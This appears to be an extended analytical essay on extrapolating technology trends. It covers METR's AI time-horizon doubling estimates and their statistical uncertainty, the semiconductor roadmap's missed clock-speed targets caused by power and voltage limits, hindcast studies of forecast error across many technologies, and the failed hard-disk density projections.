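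The METR update includes robustness checks. ErnestScribbler found a 10% margin for errors in the human times, which would put a 3.6-month doubling time between about 3.2 and 4 months. That margin leaves out errors that grow with task length, which matter most when a suite adds longer tasks.

Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, and over one year it moves from tasks whose times METR measured to longer tasks whose times METR estimated. If the estimates are all twice the true times, the chart will show four doublings that year instead of three, and the doubling time will appear to be three months. If they are all half the true times, the chart will show two doublings and a doubling time of six months. A bias shared by all the long tasks distorts the trend in this way, whereas random errors in individual tasks largely cancel out.

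Timing more people on the long tasks would reduce this risk, but a single attempt at a month-long task takes a month of a skilled professional's time and may fail.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Even perfectly measured human times would not make the scale uniform. Nguyen and Fithian write a model's chance of success on a task of human length t as

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is a constant shared by all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve, and their fit is close to straight except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

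They tested the bend by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than a straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and bent versions nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes current horizons.

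Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, directly. After they chose the best zero point and unit, the abilities matched METR's published log horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than their corrected horizons gave. They suggest that METR's straight-line fit may measure general ability on the suite more than human time, because every task influences the result, including those far from a model's horizon.

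Horizons calculated with the bent curve would grow quickly across the flat stretch, but METR's published figures follow ability instead. The flat stretch can therefore explain little of the fast growth METR recorded in 2024.

Human time is also an imperfect common scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits METR-style horizons to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The paper treats these horizons as summaries specific to that benchmark because they depend on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. A one-hour horizon on Project Euler need not match a one-hour horizon on METR's suite. Comparing the two requires models tested on both, as with any other pair of benchmarks.

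### How the fitting choices affect growth

In March 2026, a METR note on modelling assumptions compared several ways of estimating a time horizon from the same results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR's standard method estimates a separate steepness for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information. With a shared steepness, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours instead of 12.

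Correcting for noise in the task lengths brings the methods' estimates closer. The standard curve then gives 7 hours and 38 minutes, the shared-steepness curve 7 hours and 51 minutes, and an alternative from survival statistics 6 hours and 49 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, but all three figures rely on the same assumptions about the noise, and METR warns readers not to put much weight on the figures.

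The noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so removing it lowers only the end of the curve and reduces the estimated growth rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the January suite. If the horizon reached 12 hours by February 2026, it doubled every 4.5 months on average. With the corrected horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, the doubling time is 4.9 months.

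That change is modest, and most of the note's alternatives stay within METR's published intervals. The note names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, which is consistent with new tasks in January changing the growth rate by more than this correction does.

### Constant doubling as a claim about the scale

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. Their formula does show what has to hold for this to continue. At a model's 50% horizon h, the log-odds are zero, so f(log₂ h) = α ÷ β. If ability rises steadily, with α ÷ β growing by r each year, then

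doublings per year = r ÷ (slope of f at the horizon)

Steady progress in ability therefore produces a constant doubling time only where f is a straight line. The horizon's doubling time is proportional to the slope of f, so it halves where f is half as steep, even if the pace of AI research stays the same.

Nguyen and Fithian analyzed a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks. A month-long project might be only slightly harder for an AI model than a week-long one if it consists of many similar pieces, but much harder if early mistakes spoil later work.

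The table shows how much this matters for the 167-hour target. It starts from 12 hours in February 2026, with a doubling time of four months up to 30 hours and ability growing at a constant rate throughout.

| Slope of f above 30 hours | Doubling time above 30 hours | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | 2 months | December 2026 |
| Unchanged | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Twice as steep | 8 months | March 2028 |

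The dates span 15 months, the same spread that the two ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 produced. More precise measurements below 30 hours would narrow that interval but would not help to choose between the rows of this table. To choose between them, METR needs results on tasks that take several days or weeks, with reliable human completion times and models that succeed at some of the tasks and fail at others.

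A forecaster can avoid the conversion by extrapolating ability directly, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability when the meaning of the horizon is in doubt. But a target such as "a month of human work" can't be placed on the ability scale until somebody has measured how hard month-long tasks are for AI.

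## Semiconductor roadmaps and their missed clock-speed targets

Progress in chips is easier to extrapolate than progress in AI systems, because transistor counts and clock speeds don't depend on a test that can saturate. The industry also published dated targets for decades, and most of those dates have passed. Its targets for transistor density were fairly accurate, but its clock-speed targets were too high by about a factor of ten.

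### Moore's ten doublings

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in a magazine article that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. His chart had five points, one for 1959 and one for each year from 1962 to 1965. *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (Kogge, 2011) summarizes his argument that the count had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten more doublings from the 1965 count of roughly 60 gave the forecast.

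Six years of data are weak support for a ten-year forecast. If Moore's points scattered around the true line by half a doubling, the error formula used earlier for METR's chart gives a standard error of about 1.4 doublings in 1975. One standard error either way then runs from 25,000 to 170,000 components, and even that range assumes that growth stayed exponential.

The forecast was close. In 1975 Moore told an engineering conference that complexity had roughly doubled every year, but that he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. He attributed the growth to larger chips, smaller components and cleverer layouts that wasted less space, and the best layouts now had little empty space left to save. Although the data showed no sign of a slowdown, Moore predicted one because he knew what had produced the growth and could see that one of the causes was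 running out.

### How the roadmap worked

American chipmakers began publishing a joint roadmap in 1992. By 1999 it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with participants from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Full editions appeared in odd-numbered years, with updates in between.

*2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) describes how 839 volunteer experts in 12 international working groups produced the 2001 edition of the roadmap. Eight groups covered the stages from chip design to packaging, and four covered matters that affect every stage, such as measurement and defects. Each group wrote a chapter and filled in tables of targets reaching 15 years ahead.

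The tables used colors to show how far along the solutions were, with red meaning that nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required. In the 1999 edition, so many cells turned red around 2005 that engineers spoke of a "Red Brick Wall", and the 2001 edition warned that the industry might hit it as early as 2003. Chips kept shrinking anyway. One of the feared obstacles was current leaking through insulating layers only a few atoms thick. Researchers had been working on it since the mid-1990s, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips with a new insulating material. Red cells therefore identified unsolved problems but were little help in predicting whether anyone would solve them.

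The roadmappers distinguished their work from extrapolation. According to Allan and colleagues, they assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by 25% a year, then identified what the industry had to invent to make that happen. Allan and colleagues call this working "in the spirit of a challenge". The assumption is still an extrapolation, but the roadmap's main product was a list of research problems with deadlines.

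Such a list can help bring about the future it describes. A new generation of chips needs lenses, chemicals, test machines and design software from many suppliers, all ready at about the same time. With a shared date, each supplier can invest expecting the others to be ready too. Competitors also try to beat the date. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) quotes the ITRS's glossary, which acknowledges that some people regard Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

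The *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* from the ITRS's 2000 update brought the 130-nanometer generation forward from 2002 to 2001. For later years, the committee considered three scenarios and based its tables on the most optimistic. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) says the industry usually got new generations into production ahead of the ITRS's dates.

A fitted doubling time is harder to use in an industry that coordinates around a schedule, because the fitted rate partly measures the schedule. The rate is a good guide while companies can keep to the schedule by spending more and working harder, but it becomes unreliable once they meet an obstacle that effort can't remove.

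### Clock-speed targets, edition by edition

A processor's clock sets the rate at which it carries out its steps. Every full edition of the roadmap had a row for the highest clock speed on a chip, so the targets are easy to compare. The figures below come from the 2000 update (which reprints those of 1999), Allan and colleagues, and the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2007). The 1999 edition had no column for 2010, so its figure for that year is an interpolation.

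| Edition | First year | Target for 2010 | Last year | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.25 GHz (1999) | about 8.4 GHz | 13.5 GHz (2014) | 17% |
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz (2001) | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz (2016) | 21% |
| 2003 | 3.0 GHz (2003) | 15.1 GHz | 53.2 GHz (2018) | 21% |
| 2007 | 4.7 GHz (2007) | 5.9 GHz | 14.3 GHz (2022) | 8% |

The targets rose until 2003, and a short-range check of past projections would have supported them. The 2001 edition projected 3.1 GHz for 2003, and the 2003 edition started from 3.0 GHz, 4% lower.

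Then clock speeds stalled. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, a month after abandoning plans for a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Ten years later, Semiconductor Engineering noted that standard commercial processors had still not doubled the 2004 speed. The roadmap's 2003 edition set a target for 2004 that was about 10% too high. Its 2010 target was 4.5 times the speed of the 3.33 GHz Intel chip that Allan marked on his chart that year. The fastest desktop processors of 2018 reached about 5 GHz, less than a tenth of the target for that year. In 2024 Intel sold a processor that could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, which amounts to about 0.7 doublings in two decades.

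The roadmap took three years to catch up. Allan's chart shows that the 2005 edition pushed the clock-speed curve back by three years, but a footnote in the 2007 edition explains that speeds were still supposed to grow by about 17% a year. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the draft of that edition "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures of miniaturization (*Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005)). The large cut came in 2007. The target for 2018, which had been 53.2 GHz in the 2003 edition, was now 10.7 GHz. (The 2007 table is headed "MHz", which would have put the new processors at about the speed of a 1981 IBM PC.)

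Even the reduced targets were too high. The 2007 edition's target for 2010 was 1.8 times the speed of the chip on Allan's chart, and its target for 2022 was more than twice the top speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024.

According to one retrospective account, the roadmap's growth rate for clock speed fell from 41% a year in 2001 to 4% in 2013. But the 2001 edition's targets grow by only 21% a year on average, and by at most 38% in any single year. At 41% a year, 1.7 GHz would have become about 300 GHz by 2016, ten times the published target. The 41% probably describes an older trend in which clock speed doubled every two years, and Allan's chart labels one stretch of the curve with that rate. The 4% is more plausible because the roadmap's growth rate had fallen to about that level by 2011, although its measure of clock speed had also changed. Even a fall from 21% to 4% is severe,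 since it lengthens the time clock speed takes to double from 3.6 years to almost 18.

### Faster transistors and shorter cycles

During each clock cycle, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates. Designers can raise the clock speed by making the gates faster or by putting fewer of them in the chain. Clock speed historically doubled with each generation, and the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) attributes a factor of 1.4 to each method.

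Shortening the chain of gates can raise clock speed only so far. Processors of the 180-nanometer generation had a cycle of about 32 gate delays, and later editions of the roadmap assumed 12. That reduction makes the clock 2.7 times as fast but leaves little room to go further, because a clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight gate delays.

The roadmappers allowed for this. Allan's chart shows that in the 2001 edition the chain stops getting shorter after 2006, so the targets grow by 27% a year up to 2006 and by 18% afterwards. In the 2003 edition, annual growth drops from 33% to 17% after 2007. Like Moore in 1975, the roadmappers had separated the causes of growth and seen that one would soon be exhausted. But they wrongly assumed that processors could use all the speed that better transistors would offer.

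### Power and voltage

The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

From one generation to the next, lengths on the chip shrink to about 0.7 of their previous value, so twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The capacitance of each transistor, which is the charge it needs per volt, also falls to about 0.7 of its previous value.

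In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if the voltage also falls to 0.7 times its previous value, each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast while using half the power, so a square centimeter of chip gives off no more heat than before. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show different voltages and clock speeds. All figures are approximate factors per generation.

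| Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Power per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The second row is roughly what the industry had been doing, since Allan and colleagues report that voltage historically fell to 0.85 of its previous value each generation while clock speed doubled. That trend was already using up the available cooling before voltage stopped falling. The third row shows that once voltage stopped falling, power density would double every generation even if clock speed rose only as fast as the transistors improved. The last row shows that even at a constant clock speed, a chip would produce 40% more heat per unit of area if every transistor kept switching as often as before, so designers had to leave parts of it idle.

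Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak a small current even when they are off. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which increases the leakage exponentially. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by roughly ten or more. This effect depends on temperature rather than transistor size, so further miniaturization doesn't help.

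The clock-speed target in the 2001 edition of the roadmap relied on voltage falling from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016. Over the same period, clock speed was to rise 17-fold and the permitted power of a high-performance chip was to rise from 130 to 288 watts. If the total capacitance switched in each cycle stays the same, power is proportional to clock speed times voltage squared, so it would rise 2.3-fold, close to the permitted increase. But voltage stayed near one volt. At one volt, the same calculation gives about 1,800 watts for a 28.8 GHz chip, far above the 288-watt limit.

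The permitted power was also optimistic. According to the ITRS's 2011 chapter, processors settled at about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and because heat made the chips less reliable.

By 2003 the roadmap's voltage and clock-speed targets were becoming visibly inconsistent. The 2001 edition had projected that high-performance processors would reach 0.5 volts in 2013, but the 2003 edition projected that they would not do so before 2018. Yet it raised the clock-speed target for 2016 from 28.8 to 39.7 GHz. Because the projected voltage for 2016 also rose, from 0.4 to at least 0.5 volts, voltage² × frequency for that year more than doubled. A reader could have found the problem by doing simple arithmetic with figures from both editions, without predicting anything about leakage.

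Designers couldn't get around the limit by raising the voltage, which would have made the transistors faster. Naffziger (2006) pointed out in a talk to engineers that power use rises with the square of the voltage. He also showed that leakage had become uneven, varying by a factor of more than three among chips of the same design, while their top speed varied by a factor of 1.25. Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which helped software that could divide its work among them.

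### Who warned, and when

Dennard already stated in his 1974 paper that leakage current below the threshold voltage does not scale down with the rest of the transistor. In 1995 Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi explained the resulting conflict between performance and power in detail. They gave guidelines up to 2004 and expected leakage to remain manageable until then.

Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, gave the best-known warning in 1999. According to Semiconductor Engineering, he showed a conference a chart comparing the rising power density of chips with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

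The most specific warning came from the roadmappers, in the article that lists the 28.8 GHz target. Allan and colleagues write that processors that only extended existing techniques would exceed their package limits by more than 25 times by the end of the roadmap, and they mention multi-core designs as one answer. The roadmap's experts therefore knew about the problem in 2001, but the clock-speed row did not reflect it until 2007.

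In April 2002, three years after Pollack's talk, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, predicted clock speeds of 30 GHz by 2010. This was restrained by the standards of the time. Semiconductor Engineering puts the historical doubling time at close to 18 months, which would take the roadmap's 2.3 GHz for 2002 to more than 90 GHz in 2010 (the article's own figure of 10 GHz is a miscalculation). Gelsinger's forecast implies a doubling time of almost 26 months, so it already allowed for a considerable slowdown.

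The forecasters ignored good warnings, but the industry had also heard many that turned out to be wrong. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of optical lithography, the method of printing circuits with light, which experts declared finished in 1977 and again in 1986 but which was still in use in 2014. When asked years later about the roadmap's optimism, Dennard replied that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

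Still, the power warning was based on a formula, a measured trend and a cooling limit, not just a general feeling that progress must end. Anyone could work out roughly when the trend would reach the limit. A forecaster in 2001 would have learned more about future clock speeds by extrapolating power density than by extrapolating clock speed.

### Transistor density and node names

Transistor density did not depend on falling voltage in the same way, and it kept rising. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected that high-performance processors would go from 225 million transistors per square centimeter in 2005 to about 7.2 billion in 2020, a doubling every three years. Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, has 16 billion transistors on about 1.2 square centimeters, or about 13 billion per square centimeter. The comparison is rough because the M1 is a different kind of chip from those in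 the projection, but it suggests that the density target for 2020 was too low by a little less than one doubling, while the clock-speed targets were by then too high by more than three doublings.

Transistor counts are a less reliable guide, because a company can raise the count by making a bigger chip. The 2005 roadmap projected 2.2 billion transistors on a high-performance processor in 2010. Intel's Tukwila, due early that year, came close with 2 billion, but it was more than twice the roadmap's assumed size, and its density was less than half the target.

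The roadmaps tended to predict that miniaturization would slow sooner than it did. The 2001 edition projected that the time between generations would lengthen from two years to three immediately after 2001. The 2003 edition moved the change to 2003, and the 2005 edition moved it to 2004. The 2009 edition projected that processors would stay on the two-year cycle until 2013. Often the same set of tables included clock-speed projections that were far too high.

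Judging whether the industry met a target became harder as the names of chip generations stopped corresponding to physical lengths. Engineers call each generation a "node" and name it after a length in nanometers. In the 2003 edition of the roadmap, the name still referred to the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance between neighboring parallel wires. This length shrank to about 0.7 times its previous value with each new node.

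Processor makers kept reducing the number in each node's name by the same factor, but it no longer matched any dimension on the chip. Allan's slides list the expected dimensions of the "22 nm" processor node in 2011. The half-pitch was 38 nanometers, the transistor gate was 35 nanometers long as printed and 24 in its final form, and no listed length was 22.

The name could therefore make progress look faster than it was. The 2001 edition scheduled a half-pitch of 22 nanometers for 2016. Someone who saw a "22 nm" process in 2011 might have concluded that the industry was five years ahead. But the same schedule implies a half-pitch of 38 nanometers around mid-2011, so a process with the dimensions on Allan's slides was exactly on time.

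By 2013 the roadmap included nodes with names below two nanometers, and the names no longer had any fixed relation to transistor size or wire spacing. A forecaster who fits a curve to node names is extrapolating a naming convention, because marketing departments can keep multiplying the number by 0.7 for each new node whatever happens to the chips.

### Larger wafers and the end of the ITRS

Chipmakers cut chips from round silicon wafers, and larger wafers yield more chips at a time. The industry began moving to 300-millimeter wafers in 2001. The next planned size was 450 millimeters, which has 2.25 times the area.

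| Edition | Expected date for 450 mm wafers |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 2014 |
| 2003 | 2011 to 2012 |
| 2007 | 2012 |
| 2009 | Pilot lines in 2012, production in 2014 to 2016 |

The 2009 dates had strong backing. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest chipmakers, had announced in May 2008 that they would work together towards a pilot line in 2012. But at an industry panel in April 2014, two speakers stressed that economics would decide whether the move to larger wafers ever happened. According to Semiconductor Engineering, about 80% of the cost of a wafer comes from tools that process it area by area, so a larger wafer takes proportionally longer and saves little. The industry shelved the project a few years later, and leading factories still use 300-millimeter wafers.

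Larger wafers were physically possible, but equipment makers would have had to pay for a new generation of machines with little prospect of earning the money back. The roadmap could coordinate companies that each expected to gain from meeting a target on time, but a shared target does little when some of the necessary participants don't want to meet it.

The ITRS ended in 2016. By then, only four companies were still making the most advanced processors, down from nearly 20 around 2000, so there was less need for an industry-wide plan. The roadmap's last edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2021.

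The engineering association IEEE took over the work with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. The new roadmap's *Executive Summary* (2020) repeats the old ITRS volumes' notice that the document is for "technology assessment only". Its projections for the 2030s continue the node names to below one nanometer, which suggests steady shrinking, but the distance between neighboring gates levels off at around 40 nanometers. Most of the later gains in density are projected to come from stacking transistors in layers.

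### Roadmap targets plotted as data

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil used dozens of charts to argue that many technologies improve exponentially. One chart shows microprocessor clock speed from 1976 to 2016. According to its source note, the points up to 1999 come from a study of computer prices and quality by three economists, and those from 2001 onwards are clock-speed targets from the ITRS's 2002 update.

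Plotting projections alongside measurements is harmless if readers can tell them apart. But using the projected points as evidence that exponential growth will continue is circular, because the roadmappers produced them by assuming it would. The projected points also make a fitted line look more precise than it is. Points that come from a formula have almost no scatter, and points far in the future extend the range of dates, so the calculated error in the slope shrinks without any new measurements.

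The chart's projections for the years after the book's publication were wrong. Clock speeds had stopped rising the year before the book appeared.

### Goals or predictions

Defenders of the roadmap reply that its figures were goals. Even a target that everyone missed may have been useful if it led engineers to look for solutions in time. Setting targets too low also risked more harm than setting them too high. High targets meant that some research came too early or led nowhere, but low ones could leave suppliers unprepared when chipmakers needed them, so it made sense to set targets above the most likely outcome. The red cells openly marked the targets that depended on unsolved problems.

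This is a good defense of publishing ambitious numbers. It means that a missed target is not by itself a failed forecast, but also that nobody should have treated the dates in the tables as the most likely ones. A goal doesn't come with a probability, but someone planning software for 2010 processors needed to know how likely 15 GHz was.

The roadmappers did not keep goals and predictions separate. The foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends" in the industry over the next 15 years. Other working groups also based their work on the clock-speed row. According to the ITRS's 2011 chapter, past clock-speed trends had become requirements for how fast future transistors must switch. Meeting them required extremely thin insulating layers and transistors that leaked heavily, which would have made the power problem worse.

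The 2007 revision suggests that the roadmap's clock-speed figures were at least partly forecasts, not purely goals. Its footnote gives two reasons for cutting the growth rate to 8%. Designers had to keep chips within an affordable 200 watts, which is a reason to change a goal, but the cut was also meant "to reflect recent on-chip frequency slowing trends", which is a reason to correct a forecast.

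## How past technology forecasts compared with outcomes

The chip roadmaps cover one industry and may have set deliberately ambitious targets. Several research teams have tried to measure how accurate extrapolation usually is by running hindcasts on dozens of technologies. They mostly measured progress by product cost, because a fall in cost per unit means much the same for beer as for transistors.

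### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. Each series covered 10 to 39 years.

The researchers compared six formulas. In a generalized Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. The other four use annual production, add a one-year delay or combine two of these variables. For every technology and every possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year.

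The resulting 37,745 errors grew with the forecast horizon. A typical forecast is off by about 9% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty. These figures follow from a pattern in which the square root of the error, measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale, starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.025 a year.

Nagy and colleagues compared formulas for forecasting technological progress, and Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the remaining formulas. Beer and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

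### The random-walk formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and derived how fast the errors should grow. Let y be the natural logarithm of performance. (For costs, the sign is reversed.) Their model is a random walk with drift:

y next year = y this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly improvement, and the shocks are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation K. In the regression model behind the earlier error calculation for METR's chart, later years scatter around the same line even after an unusually good year. In a random walk, later progress starts from the higher level that year reached.

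A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average and extends it τ years from the latest reading. The forecast can then be wrong for two reasons:

error = sum of τ future shocks + τ × (true drift − estimated drift)

Each future shock has variance K², so the sum of τ of them has variance K²τ. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the error in the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

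variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Part of the forecast error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The rest comes from estimating the drift with limited data, and it becomes the larger part when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

For a technology with a drift of 0.10, or about 10% a year, a K of 0.15 and 20 recorded changes, the variance of a forecast ten years ahead is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.58. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the forecast level could easily be 1.8 times too high or too low. Dividing 0.58 by the drift gives the standard error in years, which is almost six for a target that the technology should reach in ten years.

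### Correlated shocks

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted.

They corrected this by letting part of each shock repeat in the following year:

yearly change = μ + new shock + θ × last year's shock

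With a positive θ, good years tend to follow good years, and a shock of 1 eventually moves the level by 1 + θ. This multiplies the variance of long forecasts by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), while K, the volatility of the yearly changes, stays the same. A θ of 0.63 best matched the observed errors and almost doubles the variance. The table applies this value to the same example.

| Years ahead | Error in level, independent shocks | Error in date | Error in level, θ = 0.63 | Error in date |
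|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | 4 years | factor of 1.6 | 5 years |
| 10 | factor of 1.8 | 6 years | factor of 2.2 | 8 years |
| 20 | factor of 2.6 | 9 years | factor of 3.6 | 13 years |

Estimating θ directly from the individual technologies gives an average of about 0.25. The higher value used in the formula probably makes up for other faults in the model, such as trends that changed partway through a series. With this one adjustment, the formula still predicted both the growth and the spread of the errors across very different products. This is good evidence for extrapolation, provided the forecaster publishes the wide range along with the predicted date.

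The hindcasts also bear on where to start a forecast and how much history to use, two choices that came up with METR's chart. For these costs, starting from the latest reading was more accurate on average than starting from the fitted line, especially over short periods. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail. On METR's chart, however, the short 2024 window has so far come closest to the results of early 2026.

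Technologies that improved faster were more volatile: across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the drift. The date error is the level error divided by the drift, and the level error grows with volatility, so fast progress doesn't make dates much more precise. With 20 recorded changes, a typical fast technology has a standard error of about three years on a date ten years away, or four years if the shocks are correlated. The example in the table has wider errors because its figures match those of solar modules, which are unusually volatile for their rate of progress.

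### Time or production

Wright's law ties technological progress to production, which seems more plausible than tying it only to time, as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared the two laws' forecasts for 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the test used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

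Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, and Moore's law, which predicts them from time, give nearly the same forecast because cumulative production grows very smoothly. If production grows by 10% a year, the yearly fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are only about a fifth as large as those in the growth of production. For solar modules, assuming that production kept growing at its past rate, both laws predicted a cost decline of about 0.121 a year on the logarithmic scale.

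Cost forecasts based on time and those based on production diverge when production growth speeds up or slows down. If making more units lowers the cost, a subsidy that doubles production will bring a cost target forward, while a collapse in demand will delay it. A fitted doubling time doesn't account for this dependence. Lafond and colleagues caution that production and cost are correlated in the data, but that this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

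### Experts against models

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews have found expert forecasts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges. People who work on a technology do, however, know about prototypes and factory plans that a cost series can't show.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked two sets of forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. One set came from structured expert surveys, and the other came from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, which they used to generate forecasts from the same period. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts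 were closer for five of the six technologies.

Experts and models were both too pessimistic about costs. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research center involved in the study, reports that central forecasts were above the actual 2019 cost in five of the six cases. The forecasts covered no more than ten years. The six technologies also shared many of the same policies and markets, so they are not six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

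In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slower than the trend predicted. Much of their sample consists of chemicals whose records end around 1970, whereas governments were heavily promoting clean energy during the period that Meng and colleagues studied. A correction for past optimism or pessimism about one set of technologies is therefore hard to apply to another.

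Expert forecasts have erred in both directions. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind-power specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

A later test suggests that experts are more useful for describing a technology than for forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked specialists how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed. The researchers then projected costs based on how fast they had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped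 actual costs by 83% to 100%. Three technologies are a small sample, but this approach can produce a forecast before a technology has a cost history.

### Hard disks: a trend that broke

The growth trend in disk storage is known as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) asked whether any newer kind of memory could replace hard disks by 2020. They set the standard for these rivals by assuming that the data stored per square inch of disk would keep growing by about 40% a year.

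A forecast that assumed 40% annual growth predicted that a small drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold more than 40 terabytes in 2020. Drives of that type on sale in 2020 held 2 terabytes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 20, equivalent to almost nine years of growth at the assumed rate.

It was obvious well before 2020 that the projection would not be met. The Register (2014) noted that drives held about 500 gigabytes per disk and that density would have to rise 44-fold in six years to meet it. That required growth of 88% a year, but capacity per disk only doubled over those six years, growing 12% a year. At that rate, a two-disk drive would not reach 40 terabytes until the mid-2040s.

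*Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a set of Seagate slides, projected that storage density would grow by 40% a year through the following decade. Anderson also warned that the existing recording method would work only up to 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch. Beyond that, manufacturers would need a new method, such as heating each spot with a laser while writing to it. As with clock speed, the forecast growth rate was left unchanged despite the known obstacle. Heat-assisted drives took much longer to develop than the industry had expected, and Seagate did not sell them in large numbers until the 2020s.

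Even after the slowdown, the hard-drive industry expected a recovery. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reports that an industry consortium projected growth of 30% a year and 100-terabyte drives by 2025. The largest drives shipping in 2025 held about 36 terabytes. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, a set of slides by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, puts actual density growth at 14% a year over eight years and slowing, compared with 33% for flash memory.

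The error also affected the question Kryder and Kim set out to answer. The predicted 40-terabyte disk never existed, so flash didn't have to match it to replace hard disks in laptops.

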